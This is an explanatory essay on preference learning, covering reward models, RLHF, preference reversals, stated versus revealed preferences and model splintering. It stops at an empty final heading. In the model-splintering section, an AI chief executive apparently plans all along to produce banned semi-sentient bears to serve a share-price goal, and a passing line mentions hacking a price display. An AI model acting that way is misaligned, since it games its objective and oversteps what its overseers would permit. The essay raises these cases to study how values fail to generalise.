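# Can neural networks learn human preferences that hold in new situations?

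## What does it mean to learn a latent preference?

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from a record of what they have chosen, compared, demonstrated or written. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula, and it is a standard step in building chatbots. The record covers only past situations, but a system that acts on people's behalf will also meet situations that nobody has judged. It is an open question how far the learned preferences hold there.

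In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) writes that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never shown this by running away from one because none has ever turned up there. He calls the general problem of predicting what people value about outcomes on which they have never shown an attitude the "value generalization problem".

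He also states it more precisely. Let V be a function that gives every outcome a number for how a person would judge it if they encountered it. On this definition, people can value things they have never thought about. Behaviour and speech reveal V only for a limited set of outcomes, S, which a machine uses to build an estimate, V′. Even if V′ matches V on everything in S, it can still differ from V on any other outcome. More data makes S bigger, but some outcomes, such as the effects of a technology that does not exist yet, are unlike anything anyone has experienced.

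How much this matters depends on what the system can do. Spotify predicts fairly well whether a listener will like an unfamiliar band, because it has data on millions of other listeners and only has to choose the next song. A system that can do more needs a V′ that is accurate over a wider range of outcomes, including far-fetched catastrophes, for which statistics are least useful.

### Preferences, utilities and rewards

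A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another. It is latent when an observer has to infer it from choices, statements or other behaviour. The evidence is either choices whose consequences the chooser bears (revealed preferences) or reports and hypothetical choices (stated preferences), and the two do not always agree.

A utility function gives preferred outcomes higher numbers. A reward function is the same idea in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent improves by trial and error. The function gives each state or action a number, and the agent tries to get the highest total. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces the habit of defining human values as preferences back to rational choice theory and statistical decision theory, and finds that this habit dominates work on aligning AI with people, under the names "reward" and "utility".

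The two words are close enough in meaning that many researchers use them interchangeably, which de Font-Reaulx thinks is a mistake. Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she does not want the flu. A program that looks for her reward function may conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. A utility function can record that she values both being vaccinated and avoiding the flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. Knowing that reason would let an observer predict her attitude to something new.

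His remedy is to compute the value of an outcome as its intrinsic worth plus the difference it makes, as the person sees it, to other outcomes. Suppose flu is worth −10 to Miriam and no flu is worth 0, and she believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 8%. Her expected loss is 0.8 with the vaccine and 2.0 without it, so being vaccinated is worth +1.2 to her, and an observer could work that out before she is offered a vaccine. By the same reasoning, de Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He concludes that human values are far more predictable than their variety suggests. This seems right for outcomes that matter because of their effects on health, safety or money. But the calculation takes the person's basic values and beliefs as inputs, so it doesn't help when a new situation puts a basic value in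 question.

### What "without explicit specification" rules out

A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Training changes these values step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, called the training data. People don't write the rule the network ends up following, and they usually can't determine it by inspecting the trained network. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the cases the network is given later.

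Learning a preference without explicit specification means learning it from evidence, such as choices, comparisons, demonstrations and ordinary text, instead of from hand-written goals and rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the appeal with a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear which function. A simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores highly but leaves the person dissatisfied.

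Real systems mix the two. The contractors in that study read a one- or two-sentence description of each task before they compared anything. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5 describes both training towards the values in a written "constitution" and using human preference judgements. So people nearly always specify something in advance, but not the verdict on the particular new case.

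### From comparisons to scores

Most preference learning of this kind rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a hidden score *r* and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge picks the first:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, the judge picks A 50% of the time. If A's score is higher by 1, the judge picks A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

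Only the differences between scores affect predictions. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and an option with a high score is better than the alternatives people saw but could still be bad. A large difference in scores also doesn't show that anyone cares a great deal. Somebody who picks the slightly sweeter biscuit every time will produce a wide gap in scores even if the choice doesn't matter to them.

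A reward model is a neural network that supplies such scores for cases it has not seen. Building and using one takes three steps.

1. People compare outputs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to rank answers that OpenAI's language models had written, using about 33,000 prompts. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

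2. Engineers fit the reward model. They take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of a text into a single number. For each pair, the network scores both answers, the formula turns the difference into a probability, and training adjusts the network to make the human's actual choice more probable. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the network scores A one point above B and the human chose A, the penalty is 0.31; if the human chose B, it is 1.31, and the correction is correspondingly larger.

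3. A second model trains against the first. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A further term in the objective holds the second model close to its starting point, so that, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, the model improves "without drifting too far from the reference model".

The reward model has to extrapolate in the last step, where Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Every answer the second model wrote was new, and the reward model's score was the only substitute for a person's judgment of it.

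The method worked well by the standard its designers set. Their labellers preferred the largest of the resulting InstructGPT models to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred a version with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues were careful to say that the procedure fits the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their own labellers and researchers.

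Two later variations change how answers are scored. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes direct preference optimization, which trains the final model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, uses a reward model that another group had already published and collects no new human judgements. The human comparisons behind that reward model then have to carry over to a new model's answers as well as to new prompts.

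### Where the idea came from

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on purchases alone. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first, so the economist doesn't need to know what the shopper was thinking. But people choose differently on different days. Random utility models, developed in psychology and economics, account for this by giving each option a stable utility plus noise that varies from one choice to the next. If the noise has a particular distribution, the model yields the Bradley–Terry formula.

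In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell extended this inference from single choices to sequences of actions. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal. The reward function can then guide decisions in new situations. If a road is closed, a machine that has inferred that a driver wants to get home quickly can still rank the detours, which it couldn't do if it had only learned to copy the driver's usual turns. Ng and Russell recognised that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, so observing that behaviour can't show which one is correct.

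Their method also needs somebody to observe. Christiano and colleagues wanted to teach tasks that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a shape nothing like a human's. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer on average. From about an hour of these comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, and it is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for that by hand. Bradley–Terry implies that human mistakes vanish as the gap in scores grows, so the team adjusted the formula to assume a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which caps any predicted probability at 95%.

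Five years later, Ouyang and colleagues applied the approach to general text instructions, and developers have kept using it. Anthropic engages workers for what it calls "preference selection", and Google (2026) lists human-preference data alongside instruction and reinforcement learning data in a summary of the training data for its Gemini models.

### Four degrees of novelty

"New situation" covers cases of very different difficulty, and success in one gives little assurance about another.

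The mildest new situation is another case of a familiar kind, such as another song or another request for a short story. Ouyang and colleagues mainly tested this. Their test prompts came from customers who were not in the training data. In a preliminary experiment, labellers whose judgements were not used in training preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original labellers did.

The next kind of new situation combines familiar features in a new way. The scorpion example belongs here, since its future owner has presumably shown his preferences about venomous things and about disturbances in bed, but never about both together. Similarly, InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English. Its training had covered both those languages and following instructions, but its fine-tuning data very rarely combined the two.

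New situations can also separate features that used to occur together. Suppose labellers prefer careful answers, and the careful answers in the collection also tend to be long. Their choices fit a preference for care and a preference for length equally well. The two preferences lead to different choices only when a short careful answer is compared with a long careless one. The labellers would know immediately which they wanted, but their earlier choices don't contain that information. A network that has learned to prefer length will choose wrongly, and nothing in its training data will reveal the error.

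The hardest cases are outcomes that existing concepts don't fit. Before mechanical ventilators, breathing, heartbeat and brain function ended at nearly the same time, so a wish to be kept alive was clear enough. A ventilator can keep a body breathing after the brain has permanently stopped working. Someone who expressed that wish in 1900 may have had no view about being kept alive in this state, and if so, no one could infer one even from a perfect record of their choices.

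These degrees do not correspond to how strange a case looks. De Font-Reaulx observes that people reliably predict that others would not want an unprecedented catastrophe, because it would destroy many things they are known to care about. An ordinary-looking case, such as a long, fluent but careless answer, can be harder.

### Predicting, representing, acting

A network can predict choices without representing the preferences behind them. For example, when people are struggling to choose between two hotels, they tend to shift towards the second if offered a third that is clearly worse than the second but not clearly worse than the first. A network has to reproduce this shift to predict their choices well, but a good account of what they want from a hotel probably shouldn't include it, since the first two hotels haven't changed.

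In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues used the same data to test how well models predicted unseen choices and how well they agreed with people's rankings. Participants had said which of two voting districts looked more compact, and small groups had separately ranked six sets of districts. One existing model, LCL, lets the weight of each feature shift with the options on offer. The team's own model, CRCS, assumes that people try to pick the best option but perceive the options with noise. LCL predicted unseen choices better, with a total error of 3,305 against 3,371 for CRCS. Agreement with the rankings was scored from 0 for none to 1 for perfect, and CRCS reached 0.622 while LCL reached only 0.286. Plain Bradley–Terry was worst on both measures, with an error of 3,432 and an agreement score of 0.162.

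The comparison is imperfect, because the team refitted the models with extra constraints before the ranking test, and compactness is more a judgement about shapes than something people want. The two goals also don't always conflict, since a hybrid of LCL and CRCS predicted choices best of all (3,276) and still reached 0.525 on the rankings. But the reversal between LCL and CRCS shows that predicting choices accurately doesn't by itself show that a model has found what lies behind them.

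Representing a preference accurately does not settle how to act on it. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking because they falsely believe it hardly affects their health, and who would not smoke without that belief. A system might predict every cigarette and correctly represent both the desire and the false belief behind it, but the record of the person's choices gives no basis for deciding whether to fetch the cigarettes.

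## Do people have preferences about situations they have never met?

A system can learn de Font-Reaulx's function V only if V exists, and there is disagreement about whether it does. One view is that people already have preferences about unfamiliar outcomes, because there is a way they would judge those outcomes if they encountered them. Another is that people often form a preference only when asked for one. A third is that preferences about new things follow from values and reasons people already have.

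### Preferences as dispositions

A preference could be a fact about how someone would react, just as a sugar cube is soluble because it would dissolve in water, even if nobody ever puts it there. De Font-Reaulx defines a person's valuation of an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it, so a man who has never smelled a durian can already prefer not to have one in his fridge. This view also explains how people can be wrong about their own preferences. A woman who is sure she would hate city life, but moves for a job and loves it, seems to have discovered a preference she already had, although the move may also have changed her.

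If people already have preferences about situations they have never met, the only problem with a new situation is missing data, and a network that generalises well enough will judge it correctly.

The phrase "if they encountered it" doesn't specify the conditions of the encounter. Chemists agree on the conditions for testing whether something dissolves, but a person can encounter an outcome when hungry or fed, rushed or unhurried, and can hear it described in different ways. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that hunger and arousal change how people weigh risks and delays. They also describe a classic experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people liked a medical treatment better when the description gave the survival rate than when it gave the equivalent death rate. If a person's judgement varies with such conditions, V has no single value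 until somebody decides which condition counts.

### Preferences that people construct when asked

The best-known evidence against a ready-made V comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets like this one:

- Bet P: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- Bet $: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

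The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers the P bet should ask more for it, but 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the $ bet every time they had chosen the P bet. The reverse inconsistency, choosing the $ bet and then putting a higher price on the P bet, was rare, and 83% of the students never showed it. Students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals.

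Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that a seller starts from the prize, here $16, and lowers that figure to account for the poor odds, but not by enough. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters less.

Higher stakes and more care didn't remove the effect. In a later experiment, 14 students played for real money, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. When they had chosen the P bet, they still priced the $ bet higher 56% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, then ran the game in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 players staked their own money and the figure was 81% (185 of 229 cases). Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed a student who had chosen the P bet all three times, but had priced it at 400 points each time and the $ bet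 at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and his choices.

It is hard to say which bet this student preferred. A network trained on his choices would rank the safer bet first, a network trained on his prices would rank it second, and both would fit their data perfectly. He does have two stable dispositions, one for choosing and one for pricing, and a network could learn both. But someone who defends preferences as dispositions in this way gives up the ranking of one bet above the other, which is what a preference was supposed to be. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic) concludes that people often construct their preferences as they answer. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares measuring such a preference to architecture rather than archaeology, because the question helps to build the preference it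 is meant to uncover.

The experiments show that when options are close or hard to compare, how people are asked can determine their answer. They don't show that this is true of all preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately matched the bets so that neither was clearly better, and presumably nobody would reverse a preference for winning $4 over losing $4.

New situations often involve such comparisons, and the effect extends beyond money. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that moral judgements can fully reverse from one task to another. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) asked 500 people in total about pairs of treatments, one more effective and the other better for quality of life. People gave more weight to effectiveness when they filled in a value to make the two treatments equally good than when they chose between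 the treatments or rated them.

There is some evidence that people have more stable underlying preferences. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shift while they are making a decision and then drift back, within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. So people do not construct their preferences entirely from scratch, but a choice can record a preference that the person no longer holds 15 minutes later.

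The same instability appears in the data that developers use to train chatbots. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. One person scored an identical exchange, in which a user writes "Hello" and the chatbot greets them back, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0 for harmfulness. These are extreme cases. Across three pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 71% of people's ratings differed by 15 points or less, and 17% by more than 30.

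Ghafouri and colleagues separate constructed preferences from "non-attitudes", which are answers people give without having a view. The scores for "Hello" look like non-attitudes, since the exchange contains hardly anything to have a view about. But one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and that answer could reasonably seem balanced one day and evasive another. This kind of variation is still informative. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can often treat this as a weak preference for A, but they don't accept this for non-attitudes or for answers that depend on wording or order.

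### Working out a new preference from old ones

People can easily rank most new outcomes because they can see how those outcomes would affect things they already care about. De Font-Reaulx builds his argument on this. We normally explain an action by a value and a belief, and he points out that we can explain a value the same way, by another value and a belief, as with Miriam and her flu vaccination. In support, he cites neuroscience research that explains much of human motivation as the brain computing expected value.

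His formula for the value of an outcome *o* is:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here *r(o)* is what the outcome is worth to the person in itself, and each *x* is another outcome that it affects. The impact of *o* on *x* is the expected value with *o* minus the expected value without it:

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x)P(x|o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x|o)\big] - \big[V(x)P(x|\neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x|\neg o)\big]$$

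The symbol ¬ means "not", and the probabilities are the person's own beliefs. Suppose flu is worth −10 to a man and no flu is worth 0. He believes his chance of catching it is 0.4 without a vaccination and 0.1 with one. The impact is (0.1 × −10) − (0.4 × −10) = −1 + 4 = +3. If vaccination has no value for him in itself (*r* = 0), it is worth +3, though nobody has seen him choose it. If he dislikes needles enough that *r* = −1, it is worth +2. If he thinks he is already immune, the two probabilities are equal and the impact is zero. A system that had only recorded "likes vaccinations" would not predict this change.

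The probabilities in the formula must describe what the vaccination would cause. If frail people get vaccinated more often, flu could be more common among the vaccinated even though the vaccine works. De Font-Reaulx rules out this kind of error by treating *o* as an intervention. The effects must also not overlap. If the −10 for flu already includes a week of lost wages, adding lost wages as a separate effect would count them twice.

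False beliefs are a harder test. Suppose the man wrongly believes that the vaccine raises his chance of flu from 0.4 to 0.5. The impact is then −5 + 4 = −1, and the formula correctly predicts that he will refuse. With the true probabilities, the impact is +3 again. The formula has an advantage over a record of refusals alone because it separates what he will choose from what he would want if he knew the facts. As with the smoker, it doesn't determine which of the two a system should act on.

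Conflicts between basic values are a more serious problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Suppose poverty is worth −10 to her, staying carries a 50% risk of it, and moving removes that risk. Moving then gains her 5 points of security, but she loses her political freedom. She should move if that freedom is worth 4 points to her and stay if it is worth 6. But she may have no rate at which she would trade one for the other, in which case the formula can't determine whether moving is good or bad for her.

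A person who prefers neither of two options need not be indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding a small bonus such as a free plane ticket to one option would make her prefer it, but it may well not. This is called a preferential gap, and experiments have found that some people have such incomplete preferences. Value-to-value inference can't supply a trade-off that the person has never made.

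### The case against preferences as the starting point

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and two colleagues, traces the problem to treating preferences as basic. It calls the usual approach "preferentist" and divides it into four theses.

| Preferentist thesis | Objection | Proposed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function | People have limited time and attention, and some values have no common scale | Model people as making sensible use of limited thinking, and allow gaps in their rankings |
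| Rational agents, including AI systems, maximise expected utility | Rationality doesn't require a complete ranking, and the theory is silent on which preferences are acceptable | Build systems whose preferences are coherent only locally, or that can reason about norms |
| Aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences | Preferences change over time and conflict across contexts | Use the standards of the system's role, such as those of a good assistant |
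| Aligning a system with many people means satisfying their combined preferences | The total may not match people's welfare, and it hides disagreements about values | Use norms that the people affected could agree on, with different norms for different systems |

The most important objection for new situations is that a preference for A over B doesn't include the reason for it. An observer who doesn't know the reason will struggle to extend the preference to C.

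*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives an example from American law, which used to hold that a landowner also owned everything above the land, to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, this rule would have let any landowner sue an airline for trespass. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. The decision probably seemed reasonable because owners lost little that they had wanted from their land, while everyone gained a new way to travel. But nobody could have reached it from the preference "ownership should extend upwards without limit" alone, because that preference always favours the landowner.

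Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options under several concepts, such as honesty, beauty or health, then weighs the results against each other as far as possible, and finally decides. The concepts extend to new cases because they come with procedures for applying them. To judge whether an unfamiliar action is helpful, for example, one estimates what the other person is trying to do and asks whether the action makes that easier. The model also allows for cases in which the weighing produces no answer.

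This is compatible with de Font-Reaulx's view that new preferences follow from old values, but it drops his assumption that everything ends up on one scale. It also fits the gambling results fairly well, since the method of asking could affect the weighing step. Its weakness is that people may understand the concepts differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" might mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Replacing "do what the user prefers" with "be a good assistant" would similarly leave the meaning of "good" unsettled.

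For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% never defined or described values and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The sample leans toward preference-based work because they drew it from papers citing four well-known works on training language models and other systems with human feedback. Still, the findings support the claim that preferentism is the default.

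Kanwal and Tran go further than Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. They describe preferences as layered, from passing wants through goals and identity to lasting values, and argue that AI systems change these layers by interacting with people. If they are right, a system that confidently guesses an unsettled preference may help create it. The system's later success in predicting the person would then be poor evidence that the guess was correct.

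### Model splintering

Even a well-understood value can stop giving clear guidance when the traits it combines no longer occur together. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this "model splintering". One of his examples is honour. In a society where honourable people kept their word, answered insults and guarded the family name, people knew what "act honourably" meant. Those behaviours later stopped going together, so someone who wants to act honourably today has to decide whether that means integrity, reputation or social standing. Past examples of honourable conduct are little help, because they tended to involve all three.

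Someone expresses a preference using a few coarse concepts, and later they or the machine adopt finer ones. There are then several simple ways to restate the old preference in the new terms, all of which agree about the old cases. The preference has splintered only if natural restatements disagree about cases that can now occur. Learning that water contains hydrogen and oxygen did not splinter anyone's preference for drinking it, because the restatements also agreed about the new cases.

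Armstrong's longer example is an AI chief executive that learned how to raise a company's share price from good and bad business decisions. It starts making semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, and gives prototypes to the shareholders. The government bans further production and the company closes. As the AI had planned from the start, the shareholders now own the only such bears, which bring them status and are excellent companions.

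"Raising the share price" and "benefiting shareholders" used to go together but no longer do in this case. People still know roughly how to compare the value of a bear with that of a lost share. It is much less clear whether creating the bears is acceptable at all. Armstrong writes that he could decide either way, and that much may depend on which analogies people think of first. He also thinks people seldom extend their values in disastrous ways. Hardly anyone would conclude, for instance, that the right way to raise a share price is to hack the display that shows it. People's existing values rule out many bad answers, even though they don't settle the question.

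### Missing detail and missing preferences

Armstrong distinguishes genuine preferences that people haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are underdefined. A learning system may not be able to tell the two apart, because in both cases several rankings fit its data but differ on the new case.

More data can resolve the first kind. For the labellers whose careful answers were also long, for example, a single comparison between a short, careful answer and a long, careless one would show which quality they want. In de Font-Reaulx's terms, V already has a value for the new case, and the comparison adds that case to those the system has observed.

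An underdefined preference has no such value to observe. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of people approve of the teddy bears when an interviewer first compares them to pets, and 30% when she first compares them to servants. If she uses each comparison half the time, 45% of her sample approves. If she uses pets three times out of four, 52.5% approves, which is a majority. A million more interviews would make the 60% and the 30% more precise but would not show which comparison is right. The output of a network trained on the answers would reflect the interviewer's mix of comparisons, but could be mistaken for what people want. Either the system needs a way to extend the old concept, such as the method Armstrong calls concept extrapolation, or somebody has to decide, as Congress did about the air.

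Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking the same person the same question again later, in different words. Stable answers are evidence of a real preference, while answers that change with the wording suggest a constructed one. However, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass this check while answering a different question from the one the developer intended. The check is also seldom possible at present, because the more widely used collections of human feedback generally lack the same person's ratings of similar prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues chose their two datasets because they contained such ratings.

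## What do choices reveal that statements do not, and the reverse?

Rephrasing a question can expose an unstable answer, but people also give stable answers that their behaviour contradicts. A man may say every January that he wants to read more novels, but spend most evenings watching short videos. A network would offer him novels if it were trained on what he says, but videos if it were trained on what he does.

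### Why words and behaviour come apart

Someone who tells an interviewer that they would pay £50 a year to protect a wetland doesn't have to pay it, so their budget doesn't limit the answer. People also like to give answers that make them look good. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) reports an online experiment in which 1,195 people decided how to split a sum of money with someone else. Their choices clustered more tightly around an equal split when the money was imaginary than when £1 was at stake. The wish to look fair may explain part of this, although an equal split is also the easiest answer for someone who doesn't want to think about it.

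Other causes affect what people do. The man with the unread novels may find the next video hard to resist, or he may open the app out of habit before thinking about how to spend the evening. De Font-Reaulx's smoker buys cigarettes because of a false belief about health. A commuter with no bus service drives to work, which shows a preference for driving over walking ten miles, but not over taking a bus. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds social pressure. Someone may put career ahead of relationships out of ambition or because other people expect it, and an observer can't tell which.

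A conflict between words and behaviour doesn't show which of them is misleading, and it may be impossible to tell a person's goals from their mistakes by behaviour alone.

### How large the gap is

Economists usually measure the gap in money, by comparing what people say they would pay with what they do pay. To find the most someone would really pay for a mug, an experimenter can ask her to name a figure and then draw a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she has to buy the mug at that price. If the mug is worth £6 to her, her best answer is £6, because saying £8 could force her to buy it for £7, and saying £4 could stop her from buying it for £5.

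In 2001 the economists John List and Craig Gallet pooled 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three when nothing was at stake. Most later estimates are lower. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies of private goods and services and found an average overstatement of 21%. Part of the difference arises because the earlier meta-analyses concentrated on public goods. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) cites estimates from 35% to 200% for surveys that ask people to put a price on things such as environmental services. Results also vary widely around these averages, and Kanya (2019) found ratios of hypothetical to real payment from 0.7 to 11.8.

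The way researchers ask also affects the answer. They can ask people directly for the most they would pay, or infer the figure from a series of choices between products with different features and prices. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the direct question was more accurate, though many marketing experts distrust it and prefer the series of choices because it resembles shopping. For everyday goods, the model in their study predicts that direct questions overstate the figure by 9% and choices by 19%. For goods that take a lot of searching and comparing, it predicts 28% and 40%. Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest that people may make the first choice in a series almost at random and then stay consistent with it, which would make their preferences look more settled than they are.

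Researchers also try warning people about the bias before they answer. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, examined 12 studies that had tested such warnings and published the wording. Three found that the warning worked, and four had mixed results.

In some tasks, people's stated and actual choices do not visibly differ. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2023) gave private investors, professional investors and students four standard tests of attitudes to risk. They found no significant difference between people whose payment depended on their choices and people whose payment did not. This may be because people have no reason to flatter themselves about a gamble.

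However, Fitzgerald points out that what people say and what they do can match on average and still hide a bias in how people respond to a change. Suppose shoppers say they would pay £3 for a bag of coffee, and they do. With a sustainability label on the bag, they say £4 but pay £3.20. A test on the plain bag would find no bias, yet the survey would overstate the label's value, at £1 instead of 20p. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that had varied both the stakes and a second factor, and found that the average gap between statements and choices was often a poor guide to the gap in the second factor's effect. Sometimes the two gaps had opposite signs. This matters for new situations because a system has to work out a new product's value from the effects of its features.

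### When behaviour misleads

Choices can mislead us about what people want, even if they seem more reliable than statements. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill.

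They turn this into a model of someone scrolling through posts or videos. The user has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side, and Kleinberg and colleagues count only the value that the forward-looking side gets. After each item, the impulsive side moves on to the next one automatically with probability *p*, which measures how "moreish" the content is. The forward-looking side stays interested after each item with probability *q*. While it is interested, an item is worth *v* to it on average. Each item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. The average number of items in a session is:

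$$\text{Length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The average value of the session to the user is:

$$\text{Value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In both formulas, the term with *q* covers the items that the user wanted, and the term with *p* covers the items they went on to consume after they had had enough. If *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, for example, the formulas give these results:

| Content | *p* | *q* | Items per session | Value to the user |
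|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

A platform that sees only session length cannot tell the last two rows apart, although the content in one is worth 10 to the user and the content in the other is worth nothing. If the platform makes its content even more moreish, the user's forward-looking side decides that visiting isn't worthwhile, and the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform is trying to make its users happy but fails because it treats time spent as a sign of happiness.

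The model shows only that this could happen. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) looked for evidence on Twitter, whose ranking algorithm predicted which tweets a user would reply to, share or linger over. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all their tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

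People rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings normally vary). But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the chronological feed, so for political content, what people said they preferred conflicted with their behaviour.

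These differences in ratings are small, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. For most tweets, engagement was a tolerable guide to what people said they wanted. The audit supports the narrower worry that engagement is least reliable as a guide for content that provokes people.

### Agreement on familiar items can hide a disagreement

A video app might have two systems for learning what a viewer wants. The app gives each video two scores from 0 to 10. "Interest" is how much the viewer cares about the subject, and "pull" is how strongly the ending makes them start another video. One system learns from the viewer's clicks and predicts them using interest plus pull. The other learns from ratings the viewer gives the next morning and predicts those using interest minus half of pull.

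| Video | Interest | Pull | Click score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread-baking lesson | 8 | 3 | 11 | 6.5 |
| Football highlights | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Council meeting | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| *New:* endless cliffhanger serial | 2 | 10 | 12 | −3 |

Both systems rank the three familiar videos in the same order, so a developer comparing their rankings would have no reason to prefer either. Then somebody invents a serial in which every ten-second episode ends on a cliffhanger. The system trained on clicks ranks it first, and the system trained on ratings ranks it last. The two systems gave different weights to pull from the start, but no familiar video had enough pull for the difference to change the order.

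The ratings could still be wrong. No familiar video scored above 3 for pull, so both systems are extending a straight line far past their data, and the viewer might enjoy the serial and feel fine about it the next morning. But the app can describe the serial to the viewer and ask about it before anyone has made an episode, while it can collect clicks only once people are already watching.

### Forecasting demand for things that don't exist yet

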